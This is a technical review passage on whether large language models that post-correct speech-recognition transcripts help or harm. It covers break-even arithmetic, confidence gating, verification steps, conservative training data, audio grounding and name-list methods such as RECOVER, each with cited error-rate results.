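Whether a corrector improves more transcripts than it harms depends on how many were correct to begin with. If p is the share of error-free inputs, b the break-rate and f the fix-rate (the share of faulty transcripts that end up with fewer errors), correction harms p × b of all transcripts and improves (1 − p) × f. The two are equal when

p = f / (f + b).

Without audio, Gemini's fix-rate on its own drafts was 24.2% to 27.8%. With a fix-rate of 25% and a break-rate of 13%, close to the result on medical dictation, the break-even point is 0.25/0.38, or about 66%.

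| Inputs already correct | Harmed, per 1,000 transcripts | Improved, per 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52 | 150 |
| 66% | 86 | 85 |
| 80% | 104 | 50 |
| 90% | 117 | 25 |

The synthetic Russian corpus was well past the break-even point. About 79% of Gemini's drafts were already correct, and text-only correction broke 31.9% of those. Per thousand transcripts, it harmed roughly 250 and improved fewer than 60, and WER rose from 2.39% to 5.17%. The true break-even point is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because a corrector can also make a faulty transcript worse, which neither rate includes.

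Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for any step in which a language model revises an earlier answer. If c is the share of wrong answers that become right and γ the share of right answers that become wrong, revision helps only when

c > γ × p / (1 − p).

The multiplier p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is 3 when 75% of the answers are already right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, even a reviser that corrected every wrong answer would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one in 19 right answers. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after receiving worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It corrected 40% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% because it had started with about five right answers for every wrong one.

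Reitich's c is stricter than the fix-rate, because a transcript that goes from three errors to two counts as fixed but not as correct. If only half of the fixed transcripts became fully correct, c would be 12.5%, and correction would reduce the share of fully correct transcripts when more than 49% of the inputs were already correct.

By this arithmetic, indiscriminate correction becomes less worthwhile as recognisers improve. If errors fell independently on the words of ten-word requests, about 35% of transcripts would be error-free at a WER of 10%. The share would rise to 66%, the break-even point in the example, at a WER of 4%, and to 82% at 2%. Real errors cluster, so even more transcripts are error-free at a given WER. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix from text, which would lower the fix-rate.

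*Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (Naderi, Hermann and colleagues, 2024) reports this decline with three sizes of Whisper. GPT-3.5 corrected one transcript at a time, with two worked examples in the prompt. On LibriSpeech's easier development set, it lowered WER from 8.51% to 6.65% for Whisper tiny and from 4.12% to 3.50% for medium, but raised it from 3.11% to 3.34% for large-v3. Ma and colleagues found the same trend when GPT-4 corrected N-best lists, but their gains shrank almost to nothing without turning negative.

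A corrector can look better or worse depending on whether we count utterances or words. Gemini's text-only correction broke 12.8% of the correct medical drafts but still lowered WER by 0.88 points, because most drafts contained errors and a long faulty draft can have several words to repair. The reverse can happen when a corrector repairs several utterances but replaces one short command with a long invention, adding more word errors than the repairs remove. Both counts give "loss of hearing" no more weight than a harmless change from "a" to "the".

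### GPT-4 and Whisper's fluent mistakes

The share of correct inputs does not explain every failure. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 correct 1,441 transcripts of dysarthric speech. GPT-4 worked zero-shot from one hypothesis and was told to make minimal changes. The last column shows what the WER would be if someone who knew the true words had discarded every correction that made a transcript worse.

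| Recogniser | Before correction | After GPT-4 | Harmful corrections discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on dysarthric speech | 31.11% | 24.26% | 21.91% |
| WavLLM | 35.85% | 27.30% | 24.74% |
| Whisper base | 34.72% | 40.99% | 29.31% |

Helpful corrections gained 5.4 points on Whisper's transcripts and harmful ones lost 11.7, whereas on wav2vec's transcripts the gain was 9.2 points and the loss only 2.4. A high share of already correct transcripts is unlikely to explain the difference, because Whisper was not the most accurate of the three recognisers here.

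The kind of error probably matters more. The wav2vec model stays close to the sounds and may write "seeseventy" for a stammered "seventy", which GPT-4 can decipher. Whisper tends to write real words that fit together but were not spoken. Phukon and colleagues conclude that Whisper's transcripts contain fewer errors that a language model can correct. Their statistical evidence is weak. Transcripts that sounded more like the reference improved more, but the correlation was only 0.08.

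Some of the damage came from how the answer was formatted rather than from a wrong guess. One recogniser transcribed "open Duolingo" as "open gulamnba". GPT-4 returned "open gulamnba corrected text open gym nba", which repeats the input, adds a label and then offers a guess. This raised the utterance's WER from 50% to 300%, though a length check would have caught it. Phukon and colleagues averaged WER over utterances, more than 90% of which had fewer than ten words, so a few such outputs could shift the result considerably.

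Newer models seem to do less damage in this setting, but they don't repair much more. In *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested zero-shot correction of single hypotheses from Mandarin conversations, with the five preceding utterances as context. The recogniser, Qwen2-Audio-7B, had a character error rate of 27.94%. Qwen2.5-7B raised it to 36.40% and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to 29.82%, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B lowered it slightly, to 27.47%. Giving the models relevant names and terms from earlier in the conversation limited the harm. It lowered the error rate after correction by Qwen2.5-14B from 35.66% to 29.04%, which was still worse than no correction.

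A prompted model can do much better with a list of hypotheses from a weak recogniser. In the West Frisian study by Hao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 repaired 1,129 errors in the unpublished text and introduced 222, about five repairs for each new error. On Common Voice it repaired 1,751 and introduced 422, or about four to one. It was weakest on extra words, removing 140 of the recogniser's insertions from the unpublished text but adding 89 of its own. These results are consistent with those from Whisper large-v3, because GPT-5.1 had more evidence in its input and far fewer of the transcripts were correct to begin with.

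### Correcting only when confidence is low

Since most of the harm comes from editing correct text, one remedy is to send the corrector only the doubtful parts. Confidence gating does this with the recogniser's own scores. A common score is based on entropy:

confidence = 1 − H(p) / ln V,

where H(p) is the entropy of the recogniser's token probabilities and V the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The score is 1 when all the probability falls on one token and 0 when every token is equally likely.

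Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, applied a more adjustable version of this score to impaired speech. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 pairs of faulty and correct transcripts from people with Parkinson's disease. The model corrected a single hypothesis from a small Parakeet recogniser. One form of gating ran the corrector only if some word's score fell below a threshold. Another put a score after every word, as in "how[1.00] many[0.85] rafelles[0.61]", and trained the model to focus on the low-scoring words. The table gives WERs.

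| | Sentences that many speakers read | Each speaker's own commands and free speech | TORGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet alone | 15.64% | 9.94% | 10.83% |
| Every transcript corrected | 4.69% | 10.56% | 20.01% |
| Corrected only if a word had low confidence | 4.55% | 9.87% | 10.73% |
| Confidence scores in the prompt | 4.95% | 9.48% | 10.58% |

The corrector had no training on TORGO, a separate collection of speech from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, and correcting every transcript there nearly doubled the error rate. In one example the corrector changed "teased", which the recogniser had right with a confidence of 0.99, to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data and forms of "tease" only seven times. The large gains in the first column probably also reflect familiarity with the training text, since other speakers in the training set had read many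 of the same sentences.

Hernandez and colleagues report that putting confidence scores in the prompt reduced WER on TORGO by 47% compared with correcting everything, but by only 2.3% compared with Parakeet's own transcripts. Five of the twelve combinations of settings they tried raised the WER of Parakeet's transcripts, and eleven raised the WER of transcripts from a distilled version of Whisper large-v3.

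Their counts of helpful and harmful edits suggest why gating achieves so little. On each speaker's own commands and free speech, the model improved 24.3% of the low-confidence transcripts and harmed 12.0%. It improved 10.1% of the high-confidence transcripts and harmed 5.0%. The model edited far less often when confidence was high, but its edits were about equally reliable in both groups, with roughly two helpful changes for each harmful one.

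Confidence scores are also rough. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught only 36% to 64% of the errors. Deleted words have no score, so the analysis left out 7,489 deletions.

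A rough gate can still prevent a lot of damage. In that test, Whisper's WER was 8%, its flags caught 54% of the errors, and 48% of the flagged words were wrong. A corrector that could edit only flagged words could therefore change about 9 words in every 100, of which around 5 would be correct. Without the gate, it could damage any of the 92 or so correct words. However, the gate also prevents nearly half of the possible repairs. Naderi and colleagues had a similar loss when they told GPT-3.5 to change only low-confidence words in Whisper tiny's transcripts. WER fell from 8.51% to 7.55%, about half of the improvement from unrestricted correction.

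Gating whole sentences protects correct words much less, because one doubtful word lets the corrector change all the others. With Naderi and colleagues' threshold, 53% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of LibriSpeech's easier test set still went to the corrector. Correction made this strong recogniser's output worse, raising WER from 2.78% to 2.86% with GPT-3.5 and to 3.21% with GPT-4.

### Checks before and after the edit

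When a recogniser returns no confidence scores, the language model can check the transcript for errors before changing it. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) built a series of such checks around DeepSeek-V2, which corrected single transcripts of read Mandarin without any training. The recogniser's character error rate was 5.06%. Each row of the table adds a step to those above it.

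| | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Plain request to correct the text | 53.10% |
| + ask first whether the sentence contains an error | 8.19% |
| + locate the error, compare pronunciations, list candidates, choose one | 7.05% |
| + try again if the model is not confident in its answer | 4.89% |
| + reject answers with a wrong format or missing steps | 4.69% |

Most of the initial damage came from insertions, text that no speaker had said, which amounted to 38.76% of the reference characters. In Fang and colleagues' examples, a model refused to answer when the transcript was a question about a hotel, continued a sentence from a novel, or repeated the word "two" many times. First asking the model whether the transcript contained any errors removed most of this damage.

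The full procedure changed 1,568 sentences. It made 383 faulty ones entirely correct and broke 98 that had been right, while most of the rest contained errors both before and after. Roughly four full repairs for each broken sentence is a good ratio for a zero-shot corrector with one hypothesis. With the stronger GPT-4o, the same checks lowered the error rate from 5.06% to 4.32%. The full procedure used about four times as many input tokens and three times as many output tokens as the plain request, which may take too long for a voice agent.

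Restricting the output to the recogniser's N-best list is a safeguard that needs fewer resources. It kept Ma and colleagues' T5 corrector from failing when the recogniser changed, but it also prevents a corrector from supplying any word missing from the list.

### Training a corrector to leave text alone

A trained corrector learns from its examples how often to edit. Pairs in which the transcript is already right teach it to copy. Others teach it to make bad edits, because the reference contains a speaker's slip or the recogniser's text gives no clue to the true words.

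Udagawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Robust ASR Error Correction with Conservative Data Filtering*, turned such pairs into further examples of copying. They trained a Japanese model, Swallow-Mistral 7B, on single hypotheses together with their pronunciation. A pair had to pass two tests:

P(reference) / P(hypothesis) ≥ 1

P(reference | pronunciation) / P(hypothesis | pronunciation) ≥ 1.

Udagawa and colleagues applied two tests to their training pairs, each of which matched the recogniser's text with a reference. A language model checked whether the reference was more natural Japanese than the recogniser's text, and a corrector that received only the sounds checked whether it could have inferred the reference. If a pair failed either test, they replaced the reference with the recogniser's text, so that the correct output was to change nothing. About 34% of all pairs needed no correction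 anyway, and 42% of the others failed a test, so the model learned to copy the recogniser's text in roughly 60% of its examples.

A further test used 21 kinds of speech that the corrector had not trained on. Without the filter, the corrector altered 43.0% of the transcripts and raised the average character error rate from 11.84% to 12.51%. With the filter, it altered 13.9% and lowered the rate to 11.69%, only 0.15 percentage points better than no correction. The filter also raised the number of test sets on which the corrector beat the recogniser from 8 to 15.

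Correctors introduce fewer errors when they receive an N-best list. Zheng and colleagues measured WER on 1,567 dysarthric utterances whose 1-best was wrong and 1,080 whose 1-best was correct. Each corrector in the table received five hypotheses.

| Corrector | 1-best correct | 1-best faulty | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 21.98% | 13.63% |
| Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | 0.46% | 21.74% | 13.66% |
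| Qwen2-7B, trained on dysarthric speech | 0.32% | 18.79% | 11.78% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on dysarthric speech | 0.54% | 19.23% | 12.13% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on ordinary speech | 5.05% | 24.25% | 16.96% |

The zero-shot corrector introduced few errors, but it fixed so few that the two effects cancelled out. Training on matching speech kept the number of introduced errors about as low and increased the number of fixes more than tenfold. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B to edit only the 1-best, it introduced even fewer errors (0.14% on correct transcripts) but lowered overall WER only to 13.33%. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining the N-best list with training.

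The two Llama-2-7B rows show how much this safety depends on the training data. The version trained on ordinary speech, from the *HyPoradise* collection, did about nine times as much damage to correct transcripts as the version trained on dysarthric speech. Some of that damage was only stylistic and would not affect a downstream model. Mismatched contractions, such as "it is" for "it's", contributed to the errors in 37.1% of the correct transcripts that the *HyPoradise* version broke.

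### How far the benefit of audio extends

Audio grounding, which gives the corrector the recording as well as the text, is the most direct way to check an edit. It kept Gemini from changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". The other two models that Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested did not edit as conservatively.

Voxtral-Small-24B, an open-weights model, rarely edits. When it corrected its own drafts from text alone, its fix-rate was only 1.5% to 3.8%. When it also had the audio, it repaired more words on all three corpora, but it did more damage to the independent recogniser's text on the two Russian corpora and less on medical dictation. Adding audio still gave a better net result on two of the three corpora. One was medical dictation, where text-only correction raised WER by 0.86 points and correction with the recording lowered it by 1.01.

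GPT Audio, which Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested only with both the recording and the recogniser's text, raised WER by more than eight points on two of the three corpora. Its break-rates there were 21.3% and 31.4%, as bad as Gemini's without audio. The researchers hypothesise that audio restrains a model that edits too much and encourages one that edits too little, but GPT Audio does not fit this explanation well. Alternatively, Gemini may have transcribed the recording again and ignored the recogniser's text, which would produce few repairs and little damage.

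*Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* compares two trained correctors, the text model Llama 3.2 1B and the audio model Qwen2-Audio. Both were trained on the same 27,000 examples of customer-service speech and received confusion networks from three recognisers, but Qwen2-Audio also received the recording. It had the lower WER on 10 of 11 test sets. On insurance calls, for example, its WER was 9.45%, compared with 11.18% for Llama and 13.53% for the best single recogniser. Qwen2-Audio is also several times larger than Llama, so the audio may account for only part of the difference.

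On LibriSpeech, both correctors produced worse transcripts than NVIDIA's Parakeet, one of the three recognisers, did alone. Parakeet's WER on the harder test set was 3.08%. After correction, WER was 5.21% with the text model and 4.50% with the audio model, which had access to the recording, even though both models received Parakeet's transcript. Parakeet's training data included LibriSpeech, which gave it an unusual advantage, but the same problem could arise wherever one recogniser is already very accurate.

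## Whether words missing from every hypothesis can be recovered

A corrector can write a word that no hypothesis contains, as GPT-3.5 did when it turned "xinnepec" into "Sinopec". The extent of this advantage over reranking depends on where the missing word comes from.

### What the hypotheses cannot supply

Let A be the recording, H the list of hypotheses that the recogniser computes from it, and K everything else the corrector has, such as its training, a list of names or retrieved text. If K was fixed before the speaker spoke and the corrector computes its output C from H and K, then

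I(C; A | H, K) = 0.

As with a single transcript, the corrector's output adds no information about the recording. A more capable corrector uses H and K better but has the same limit. Taking more samples from the recogniser or running a second recogniser helps, because both use the audio again and so change H.

A text-only corrector can therefore only judge which word best explains the text. By Bayes' rule,

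P(w | H, K) ∝ P(H | w) × P(w | K).

The first factor is the probability that the recogniser would produce these hypotheses if the speaker said w. The second is how probable w was before anyone looked at the hypotheses.

The drug name "oxyconosol" from the medical dictations shows how the two factors interact. The spelling suggests oxiconazole, an antifungal, but a corrector can make that match only if it has encountered the name. Oxycontin is far more common in ordinary text, so the second factor favours it, which may be why Gemini chose it when it had no audio. A list of the antifungals that a clinic prescribes would probably be enough to identify the drug.

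A list of names or other words can't help the corrector choose between "fifty" and "fifteen", because both are already in its vocabulary. Suppose all five hypotheses contain "fifty" in 90% of cases where the speaker said "fifty", and in 5% of cases where the speaker said "fifteen". If both amounts are equally common, then when all five hypotheses contain "fifty", the odds are 18 to 1 that the speaker said it. The corrector should leave the word alone, even though it will be wrong one time in 19. Evidence about this payment, such as Anna's request in the payment app, would change the odds.

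In *SpeakPay* (2026), a study of spoken payments in Nepali, 25 of 60 test utterances still had exactly one wrong number after the researchers adapted Whisper to financial speech. The model wrote 50000 for 5000, 5800 for 800 and 120000 for 20000. These are all valid amounts, and the study concludes that a payment system must ask the user to confirm. Errors in numbers were also among the most harmful in the tool-calling experiment by Wang and colleagues.

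Reference numbers are easier to repair if the system knows which ones exist. *Auto Review* (2025), which extracts information from business phone calls, describes transcripts that drop a zero from "10001234" or add one to a similar number. A company could check the transcribed number against its own records, since a wrong number would usually match none of them.

In very noisy speech, the list and prior knowledge may both be inadequate. *Ask, Don't Guess* also tested dinner-party recordings on which the recogniser got about 64% of words wrong. Always choosing the best of five hypotheses would have removed only 27% of the errors, and Gemini 3.8 Flash removed 5% by correcting the list. Asking speakers to repeat phrases removed 13% to 18%, though it required about as many interruptions as in the paper's meeting test.

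### What a model can supply from its own training

In the West Frisian study, GPT-5.1 supplied missing words from its knowledge of the language, but less reliably when the recogniser had left a word out entirely. According to Hao and colleagues, it restored 124 of the 352 words missing from the 1-best transcripts of unpublished text (35%), whereas it removed 62% of the extra words. Dropped words are harder to correct because they may leave no trace in the transcript. Some of the restored words may have appeared in lower-ranked hypotheses.

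Specialist vocabulary is harder to recover. Kudryavtsev and colleagues used synthetic Russian sentences about science and measured the share of marked technical terms that appeared in each transcript. Gemini's own drafts had 69.0% of the terms, and correction from text alone lowered this to 66.1%. The independent recogniser's text had 65.5%, which text-only correction raised to 67.5% and correction with the recording raised to 69.7%. These shares are surprisingly low for transcripts with a WER of 2% to 4%, probably because the count misses inflected forms, so the differences between them are more informative than the shares themselves.

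A small model may have learned almost none of the names required for correction. Pusateri, Walia and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Correction of Named Entity Speech Recognition Errors*, trained OpenLLaMA 7B to correct transcripts of synthesised music requests from one of Apple's recognisers. For the least popular artists and titles, WER fell only from 7.98% to 7.84%. When the program also searched a catalogue of 2.6 million names and gave the model the closest match, WER fell to 4.87%. The test names did not appear in the training data, so the catalogue must have supplied nearly all of the improvement.

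### How RECOVER uses a list of names

Kumar and Sachdeva's system, RECOVER, is given a list of names and technical terms and may insert only terms from that list. It works on the text that a recogniser returns, so it also suits commercial services that give no access to their internals. The main version uses Whisper large-v3 and GPT-4o.

First, Whisper transcribes each segment of audio five times at different temperatures. The program then searches the list for phrases that resemble something in the hypotheses and gives each phrase a score:

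score = 1.0 × exact word matches + 1.2 × best spelling similarity + 0.6 × phonetic match.

Spelling similarity is 1 minus the number of letter edits divided by the length of the longer word. The phonetic match is 1 if the consonant-sound codes for the phrase and a hypothesis start the same way, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Whisper writes the company name "Cytiva" as "citeva". Two of the six letters differ, so the spelling similarity is 0.67. The words sound alike, so the phonetic match is 1. The score is 1.2 × 0.67 + 0.6, or about 1.4. GPT-4o receives the 200 highest-scoring phrases.

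The next step is fusion, which settles the transcript that GPT-4o will edit. Kumar and Sachdeva compared several ways of doing it:

- 1-Best uses only the transcript from temperature 0.
- Entity-Aware Select takes the hypothesis that contains the most listed phrases, and prefers the longer one in a tie.
- ROVER Ensemble holds a word-by-word vote.
- LLM-Select gives GPT-4o all five hypotheses and lets it choose one and propose edits in the same call.

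GPT-4o may only propose replacing a stretch of text with one phrase from the list, and may not change grammar or punctuation. A program then rejects any replacement that is not on the list or whose spelling similarity to the original text is below 0.5. For example, it accepts replacing "Citeva" with "Cytiva" but rejects replacing "star" with "Cytiva" because their similarity is only 0.17.

Finally, a second call to GPT-4o, the critic, compares each surviving edit with all the hypotheses and accepts or rejects it. It can also flag a name that the first call missed, which triggers one more search and another round of edits. This happened in 2% to 12% of segments and added a correction in fewer than 5%.

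### Results on five kinds of speech

Entity-phrase word error rate (E-WER) counts errors only in reference words that belong to names or terms on the list. The table shows both error rates before and after correction with LLM-Select.

| Speech | WER before | WER after | E-WER before | E-WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 12.34% | 12.39% | 15.88% | 9.76% |
| Air-traffic control | 35.80% | 33.70% | 41.95% | 34.63% |
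| Medical recordings | 12.96% | 9.79% | 15.59% | 11.94% |
| Read sentences (Common Voice) | 9.96% | 9.79% | 17.94% | 9.16% |
| Dialogues naming films | 7.17% | 7.07% | 3.19% | 2.78% |

E-WER fell by 13% to 49%, but WER barely changed on three of the five sets. In the earnings calls, names make up only 1.75% of the words. The medical list covers far more of the speech, about 84 words a minute, which helps explain why WER fell so much there.

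The name lists matched the test data unusually well. The earnings-call list came with the recordings and consists of names that occur in them. Common Voice has no such list, so Kumar and Sachdeva made one by running a name tagger, apparently over the test sentences themselves. A hospital or an airline may have a list nearly this good, but a general-purpose assistant does not.

Air-traffic speech shows how much the choice of fusion method matters.

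| Fusion method | Earnings WER | Earnings E-WER | Air-traffic WER | Air-traffic E-WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.34% | 15.88% | 35.80% | 41.95% |
| 1-Best | 12.52% | 9.64% | 39.05% | 37.35% |
| Entity-Aware Select | 12.37% | 9.50% | 40.04% | 34.96% |
| ROVER Ensemble | 12.27% | 9.59% | 40.54% | 36.93% |
| LLM-Select | 12.39% | 9.76% | 33.70% | 34.63% |

Merging the hypotheses by vote got more callsigns right but raised air-traffic WER by 4.7 points. Kumar and Sachdeva attribute the increase to inserted words, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 1-Best merges nothing and still raised WER by 3.3 points. Some of the increase must come from the edits themselves, or from starting with a poor transcript that LLM-Select would not have chosen.

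On the earnings calls, 1-Best did slightly better on names than LLM-Select, so the four extra samples added nothing. Because 1-Best had only one transcript as input, every name it restored had been missing or garbled in that transcript. The extra samples did help on Common Voice, where E-WER was 12.37% with one hypothesis and 9.16% with LLM-Select.

Transcripts from different recognisers contain more of the missing names than samples from one recogniser. When Kumar and Sachdeva took one hypothesis each from Whisper and four commercial services, the alternatives held three to four times as much usable evidence as Whisper's own samples. Voting then worked best, with an E-WER of 7.44% on the earnings calls, compared with 13.73% for AssemblyAI, the lowest for any single recogniser. AWS Transcribe had the lowest WER of the five, 9.11%, but the highest E-WER, 22.97%.

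### How much the list contributes

Kumar and Sachdeva also ran six simpler correctors on the earnings calls. These correctors and the version of RECOVER in this comparison all used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | WER | E-WER | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.34% | 15.88% | none |
| Choose one of five hypotheses | 12.54% | 15.82% | not reported |
| Correct the 1-best, no examples | 12.84% | 14.09% | not reported |
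| Correct the 1-best, three examples | 12.65% | 14.05% | not reported |
| Rewrite from five hypotheses | 13.10% | 13.82% | not reported |
| Rewrite from five hypotheses, with names | 12.82% | 10.97% | 7.93% |
| Correct the 1-best, with names | 12.55% | 10.60% | 5.85% |
| RECOVER | 12.48% | 11.40% | 0.21% |

Choosing among the hypotheses had almost no effect on errors in names. Rewriting without a list of names removed at most 13% of name errors, while every method that used the list removed 28% to 33%. A plain prompt containing the 1-best hypothesis and the retrieved names did better on names than RECOVER, using a single call.

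RECOVER's advantage over the plain prompt is that it changes less of the rest of the transcript. The plain prompt changed 5.85% of all words and increased the number of missing words by 1,502, while RECOVER increased it by 396. WER barely differs between the two, so most of the plain prompt's other changes must have been neutral in the scoring or balanced by repairs. RECOVER's smaller edits are probably safer for a downstream model that acts on exact wording, though Kumar and Sachdeva did not test one.

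The weaker corrector, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse outside the earnings calls. It reduced E-WER by 28% on the calls, but by only 13% on Common Voice, 9% on medical speech, 7% on the film dialogues and 2% on air-traffic speech, where WER also rose to 37.53%. The open-weights Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better on the earnings calls, with a 30% reduction. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and a stronger one might gain more from the same list.

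With GPT-4o, RECOVER cost $13.57 per 1,000 segments of about a minute each, or roughly 73 cents per hour of audio. With GPT-4o-mini, it cost $0.84 per 1,000 segments, compared with $0.29 for the plain prompt with names. The language model calls took a median of 6.1 seconds per segment with GPT-4o and 5.6 with GPT-4o-mini, in addition to the time for Whisper's five transcriptions. That is acceptable for processing recorded calls overnight but too slow for most live conversations. Shorter requests might take less time, but the edit and the critic's check must still run in sequence.

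### Adding candidates by sound before reranking

Reranking can also recover a missing word if another program adds it to the list first. *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* (Van Gysel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Apple's voice search on televisions. In its example, a user asks for the film *Pandorum*, but the recogniser transcribes "play Pandorum" as "play Pandora", and the assistant opens a music app.

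After the recogniser has finished, a second acoustic model transcribes the utterance as a string of speech sounds. A search then looks for word sequences that could have produced that string and that are likely under a language model trained on voice queries. The search allows for missing, extra and changed sounds, with probabilities learned from past errors. For instance, getting from the sounds of "Sherhams" to "Sherlock Holmes" means restoring three sounds and changing two.

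The system adds the ten best results to the recogniser's top hypothesis and compares all eleven with the audio again. A small model then combines the acoustic, phonetic and language-model scores to choose one. Text-only correctors and *ProGRes* lack this final check against the audio.

| Queries | Without added candidates | With added candidates | Best candidate always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play" and a film title | 4.79% | 4.58% | 2.94% |
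| Film title only | 5.80% | 5.37% | 3.47% |
| General requests | 5.92% | 5.92% | 4.00% |

The last column shows the oracle WER of the enlarged lists. The sound search often found a better candidate, but the reranker closed only 11% of the gap on the first set and 18% on the second. Van Gysel and colleagues found that most of the gain disappeared without the language-model scores, because several titles may fit the sounds about equally well. Removing all information about sound also made results much worse, since the most popular title would then tend to rank first whatever the user had said. The method needs access to the recogniser's acoustic models, which commercial services seldom provide.

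*Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (Singh, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) describes G-SPIN, a system that generates candidates without returning to the audio. It flags suspect words, uses a graph of similar-sounding words to propose replacements, and has a language model choose among them. English WER fell from 60% to 32%, while the best competing corrector reached 37%. In Spanish, Telugu and Hindi, G-SPIN's lead was between one and three points. The starting error rates were 47% to 60%, so these results are weak evidence of what the method would add to a strong recogniser.

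### Retrieving earlier mistakes

Retrieval can supply examples of the recogniser's past errors instead of names. In *GEC-RAG*, Robatian, Hajipour and colleagues (2025) transcribed the Persian training recordings of Common Voice with Whisper large-v3 and stored each transcript with its true text. For a new transcript, the program finds the five stored transcripts with the most similar wording and gives GPT-4o those pairs as examples. In terms of Bayes' rule, the pairs give the model information about P(H | w), the probability that the recogniser outputs the hypotheses H when the true words are w.

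One speaker asked whether someone could change a hundred-dollar note, and Whisper misspelled "dollar". GPT-4o didn't correct the misspelling when the prompt included five random examples. It did correct it when the prompt included retrieved examples, one of which was about a forged ten-dollar note and contained the same misspelling beside the correct word.

| Input to GPT-4o | Test WER from 1-best | Test WER from 5-best |
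|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.09% | not applicable |
| No retrieved examples | 32.04% | 26.26% |
| Examples from the training set | 24.29% | 21.47% |
| Examples from a collection ten times larger | 6.84% | 7.22% |

The third row is good evidence that retrieved mistakes help. The last row needs more caution because the additional recordings came from the same Common Voice collection, in which several people often read the same sentence. Robatian and colleagues excluded the test recordings but describe no check for other recordings of the test sentences. If the larger collection contained some, GPT-4o could copy the answer. That would also explain why five hypotheses no longer helped.

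Past errors are of little use for correcting a name that nobody has said before. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* (2025) creates training pairs from a list of rare words. A language model writes sentences containing each word, speech synthesisers read them aloud in several voices, and the recogniser transcribes the speech. Each transcript is then paired with its original sentence. The corrector also receives a phonetic version of the 1-best, to discourage it from choosing a listed word that sounds wrong.

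### When the right name is absent or a wrong one is closer

Kumar and Sachdeva deleted part of the list of names for the earnings calls and ran RECOVER again with GPT-4o-mini. E-WER rose from 11.40% with the full list to 13.34% with half of it and 14.60% with a quarter, still below the 15.88% without correction. WER stayed between 12.48% and 12.51%. They conclude that when a name is missing from the list, RECOVER misses a chance to correct an error but does not introduce a new one.

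WER and E-WER can miss wrong substitutions when the right name is absent from the list. A similar name from the list may take its place, and if the original word was already garbled, one wrong word replaces another and neither measure changes. Precision, the share of names in the transcript that are correct, would reveal these errors, but the results for shortened lists do not include it. Even with the full Common Voice list and GPT-4o, precision fell from 97.6% to 91.7%, while the share of spoken names that RECOVER got right rose from 70.1% to 84.2%.

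RECOVER's spelling formula shows how easily a wrong name can qualify.

| Text from the recogniser | Possible replacement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| oxyconosol | oxiconazole (right) | 0.64 |
| oxyconosol | oxycontin (wrong) | 0.60 |
| pandora | pandorum (right) | 0.75 |
| chorioamnionitis | chorioretinitis (right) | 0.75 |
| fifty | fifteen (right) | 0.57 |

All five replacements score above the 0.5 floor. If a clinic's list contained oxycontin but not oxiconazole, only the critic could prevent the patient's antifungal from being replaced with an opioid. In the last three rows, the recogniser's text is a real name or word. If that text is also on the list, it matches exactly and scores higher than the right answer.

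More candidates do not necessarily help. In the music catalogue, the closest name by sound was correct for about 84% of requests, and the five closest included the correct name for about 91%. But giving the corrector five names per query instead of one brought no clear improvement and sometimes raised WER. Pusateri and colleagues conclude that their model could not distinguish between similar-sounding names, so the best policy was to use the closest one. Bao does the same with names in spoken questions before searching for documents.

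Long lists can also mislead models that have the audio. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) gave speech LLMs lists of words that might occur in a recording. With only relevant words on the list, the models recognised those words much better, but adding 250 irrelevant ones made their results on the listed words between 39% and 570% worse. Filtering the list first prevented most of this decline. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) notes that such methods have long been known to write listed words that nobody said. RECOVER's filter seems to protect it fairly well. Adding 769 names of companies and executives absent from the calls raised its E-WER only from 11.40% to 11.78%.

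When two listed names sound alike, the rest of the conversation may show which one fits. *DANCER* (2024) attaches a description to each name for this purpose, and *MedSpeak* (2026) gives its corrector a graph of how medical terms relate in meaning as well as in sound. Chorioamnionitis is an infection of the membranes around a fetus, and chorioretinitis is an inflammation in the eye, so a mention of the patient's sight could indicate the second. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) found that the language model improved names in classroom recordings only when it had both relevant lesson text and explicit pronunciation information. The prompt includes an instruction to leave a name unchanged if no similar-sounding alternative fits the sentence. That instruction can't help with "play Pandora", because the request already makes sense.

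## How much downstream loss the methods recover

Correcting a misrecognized name helps only if the downstream model then gives a better answer. Few experiments check this, and even fewer report all the scores needed to calculate what share of the downstream loss was recovered.

### Questions that need several documents

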